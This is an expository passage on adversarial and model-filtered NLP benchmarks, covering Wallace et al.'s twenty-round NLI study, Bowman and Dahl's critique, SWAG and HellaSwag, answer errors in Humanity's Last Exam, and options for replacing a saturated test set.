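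### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few to show the benefits. Running 20 rounds on the scale of ANLI would have taken years, so they used only ten paragraphs as premises, taken from old books including science, history, biography and fiction. The only labels were entailment and non-entailment.

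They collected hypotheses in three ways at the same time, with different workers for each:

- No model: workers wrote hypotheses without seeing any model's answers.
- Fixed model: workers tried to fool the same RoBERTa-large model in all 20 rounds.
- Updated model: workers started with that RoBERTa model, but after each round the researchers trained it further on everything collected so far.

Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round and 11,000 in total. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis. The researchers kept a hypothesis if the first three agreed or, after two more people labelled it, if four of the five did.

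For the main test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. They covered many kinds of inference and did not write against a model. The researchers collected 15 crowdworker labels for each hypothesis and removed the 21 hypotheses with nine or fewer correct labels. They then estimated human accuracy at 93.2% from five further labels per hypothesis.

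Data collected without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its advantage disappeared. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors when trained on the updated-model data than when trained on the no-model data. Its accuracy with the updated-model data was 84.4%, which implies about 79% with the no-model data. Its accuracy with the fixed-model data was between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

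The updated-model examples cost about twice as much each because they took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues argue that these examples were still better value, since accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off. Their argument applies only to large projects, because ordinary data gave higher accuracy for the first four rounds even with equal numbers of examples, and a small budget would buy about twice as many ordinary examples.

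The researchers also compared the three datasets and used them to train ALBERT, a model that none of the writers had tried to fool:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
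| Share of the more common label (%) | 58.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test (%) | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the updated-model data is more varied and has fewer cues, but both differences are smaller than they first appear. Longer hypotheses naturally contain more two-word sequences, and the updated-model hypotheses were 20% longer than the ordinary ones but had only 10% more distinct sequences. Hypothesis-only scores are 16.9 points above the majority rate on the ordinary data and 15.1 points above it on the updated-model data, so most of the apparent reduction in cues comes from a better balance of labels. The fixed model's data has the smallest gap, at 13.0 points.

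ALBERT gained 2.7 points from the updated-model data compared with the ordinary data, about half of RoBERTa's gain. Some, but not all, of the benefit therefore seems specific to the kind of model the writers were trying to fool.

The benefit also did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and the mismatched half of MNLI, models trained on any of the three datasets did about as well as the original RoBERTa, which had not been trained on any of them. This fits the results of Kaushik and colleagues better than the headline figure suggests. Over many rounds of adversarial writing, models learned more about the passages the writers used, but there is no sign that they got better at inference in general.

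### The case against adversarial tests

Both experiments measured the value of adversarial examples for training. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to using them as tests. They agree with Dynabench's founders that the standard benchmarks had stopped working, and propose four criteria for better ones:

- Validity: a higher score should mean that a model is better at the task, so the test has to cover the full range of language and skills involved and be mostly free of cues.
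- Reliable labels: the test should have few mistakes and a sensible way to deal with ambiguous examples.
- Statistical power: the test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- Social bias: the test should reveal harmful biases and should not reward models for having them.

Bowman and Dahl believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. They thought that collecting examples a model gets wrong doesn't address why benchmarks fall short. It lowers scores, but bad labels or odd examples can lower scores as easily as a good test can.

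Their main objection is that a model can score well on such a test by being different from the adversary instead of better. Suppose an adversary gets 100 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model A corrects 20 of the adversary's errors and makes no new ones. Model B makes as many errors as the adversary, but mostly on other examples.

| | Errors on the 1,000 examples | Errors shared with the adversary | Ordinary accuracy | Score on the adversarial test |
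|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 92% | 20% |
| Model B | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

Model A is the best of the three, but Model B scores highest on the adversarial test, by 70 points. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this, for instance by avoiding the adversary's pre-training data so that a new model makes different mistakes.

They also object that this kind of selection removes whatever the adversary already does well, even if the task requires it. This happened in Kaushik and colleagues' data. In equally large samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions people wrote to try to fool BERT and only 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so a test set made of its errors would hardly check whether a new model can find dates too.

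Kiela and colleagues discuss several of these problems in a paper published the same month. They argue that people who rely on a system in a critical setting need to know how it performs in the worst case, which an average over ordinary examples doesn't show. To limit dependence on one adversary, they recommend using several models of different designs, though they admit that no group of current models can represent every future one. They also recommend keeping all the earlier rounds, along with good conventional tests, so that a model can't improve on the newest examples while getting worse at older ones.

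Using several adversaries should help with Bowman and Dahl's main objection but can't fully answer it, because models trained on similar text may share weaknesses that a very different model lacks. Phang and colleagues found that rankings changed with the adversary, which suggests that the concern is justified. Keeping conventional tests does more for coverage, because they still cover the skills that the adversaries have mastered.

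The two sides are closer than their papers suggest. Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool several systems and each system is scored on how difficult it was to fool. No model in such a competition has to answer examples selected from another model's errors. Bowman and Dahl would hold these competitions occasionally and use a conventional benchmark in between. Kiela and colleagues also want to combine adversarial examples with ordinary ones. The two sides still disagree about whether a fixed collection of one model's errors should be the main test for other models.

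Bowman and Dahl themselves propose making conventional tests better and larger. They suggest having experts fill gaps in crowdworkers' examples, or paying bonuses to workers who avoid overused words. Most of the expense would come from size, because small improvements in accuracy take many more examples to detect. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in 20, as does going from 98% to 98.1%, but a few thousand examples are enough to detect the first improvement, while the second takes about a hundred times as many. If writing an NLI pair takes one minute and labelling it takes 45 seconds, 500,000 pairs with ten labels each would need about 71,000 hours of work, which would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour.

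Adversarial examples cost more than ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues estimated that writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. They thought ANLI would be worth the extra money if it lasted longer. It has lasted longer than MNLI, since its third round still clearly separated larger from smaller models in 2024 and 2026.

### Later tests made of model failures

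Researchers can also renew a test by rerunning an automatic filter with a stronger model. The task in SWAG, a 2018 dataset, is to choose the most plausible ending to a description of a scene. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the makers kept those that a group of simple classifiers could not tell from real ones. Potts recounts in *Analysis methods in NLP* that people got 88% right and the best models less than 60%, but that BERT soon reached 86%. BERT still got about 75% when it saw only the endings, so the endings contained cues that the simple classifiers had missed.

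HellaSwag replaced SWAG in 2019. It used a better language model to write the wrong endings, BERT to filter them, and longer texts that included how-to articles. BERT's accuracy fell to 47%, while people got 96% right. BERT was still the best of the models tested, even though it had helped to filter the endings. An adversarial test therefore doesn't always reverse the ranking of models, though BERT was also much stronger than most of the others.

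Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, applies a similar rule to expert-level academic questions. Several leading models tried each question before human reviewers saw it. All of the models had to fail a question with a short exact answer, but one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. Unlike ANLI's writers, the people who wrote these questions were specialists, and checking an answer could require knowledge that few others have.

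Wrong answers were a problem here too. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. A later review for the exam's makers found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of subjects. If these rates are right, someone with perfect knowledge would score only about 71% to 82% on those questions. The exam could still distinguish between models when Akhtar and colleagues studied it, but as scores approach that limit, further gains may partly come from matching its wrong answers.

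### Choosing a replacement

When an NLI test set wears out, its builder can write new templates, collect another round of adversarial examples, have a language model write new pairs, or move to a different task. The best choice depends on what the old test was for.

New templates work well for testing a particular shortcut, as HANS did. They take little work to produce, each template determines the label, and a few linguists can check every construction. The builder can also generate new sentences whenever the old ones may have leaked into training data. But more sentences from the HANS templates would add little, so the new test needs new constructions and preferably more natural sentences. It will still miss any weakness that the builder didn't think of.

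Another adversarial round is the best way to look for unknown weaknesses, but it gets more expensive as models improve. ANLI's round 3 needed 2,400 verified errors for its development and test sets. At that round's error rate of 8.6%, people had to write about 28,000 examples. If the adversary made verified errors on only 1% of examples, people would have to write 240,000, and a larger share of the apparent errors would be bad labels. A builder who can afford this should use several kinds of model as adversaries and leave those models out of the ranking. Adding a random sample of the examples that the models got right would preserve some coverage of what they already do well.

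If the aim is to compare a few current models, an adversarial competition may be a better use of effort than a new fixed test. The organiser could randomly assign writers to models, give everyone the same premises, and report how often each model makes a verified error. Writers would then look for their assigned model's own mistakes. The results would not be directly comparable with those of a later competition, because the writers and their skills would change.

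Model-written pairs are most useful when the builder needs many examples, either for training or to detect small differences. Most of the money would go to the people who check the labels, as with WANLI. A test set needs more careful labelling than WANLI's two votes per pair, and the builder should check both sentences for cues. The builder should also ask the model for difficult, varied pairs, since simple ones are unlikely to challenge current systems.

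A different task makes sense if most of the remaining errors on NLI are disagreements about the label. Another set of NLI pairs would have the same problem unless its makers changed the labels or the scoring. Switching tasks means giving up comparisons with earlier results, and the new task may not last long either. When researchers assembled SuperGLUE in 2019 to replace GLUE, they rejected most of the tasks others proposed because BERT already matched or beat crowdworkers on them. BERT left clear room for improvement on only eight, and by 2021 Bowman and Dahl considered all of them effectively saturated.
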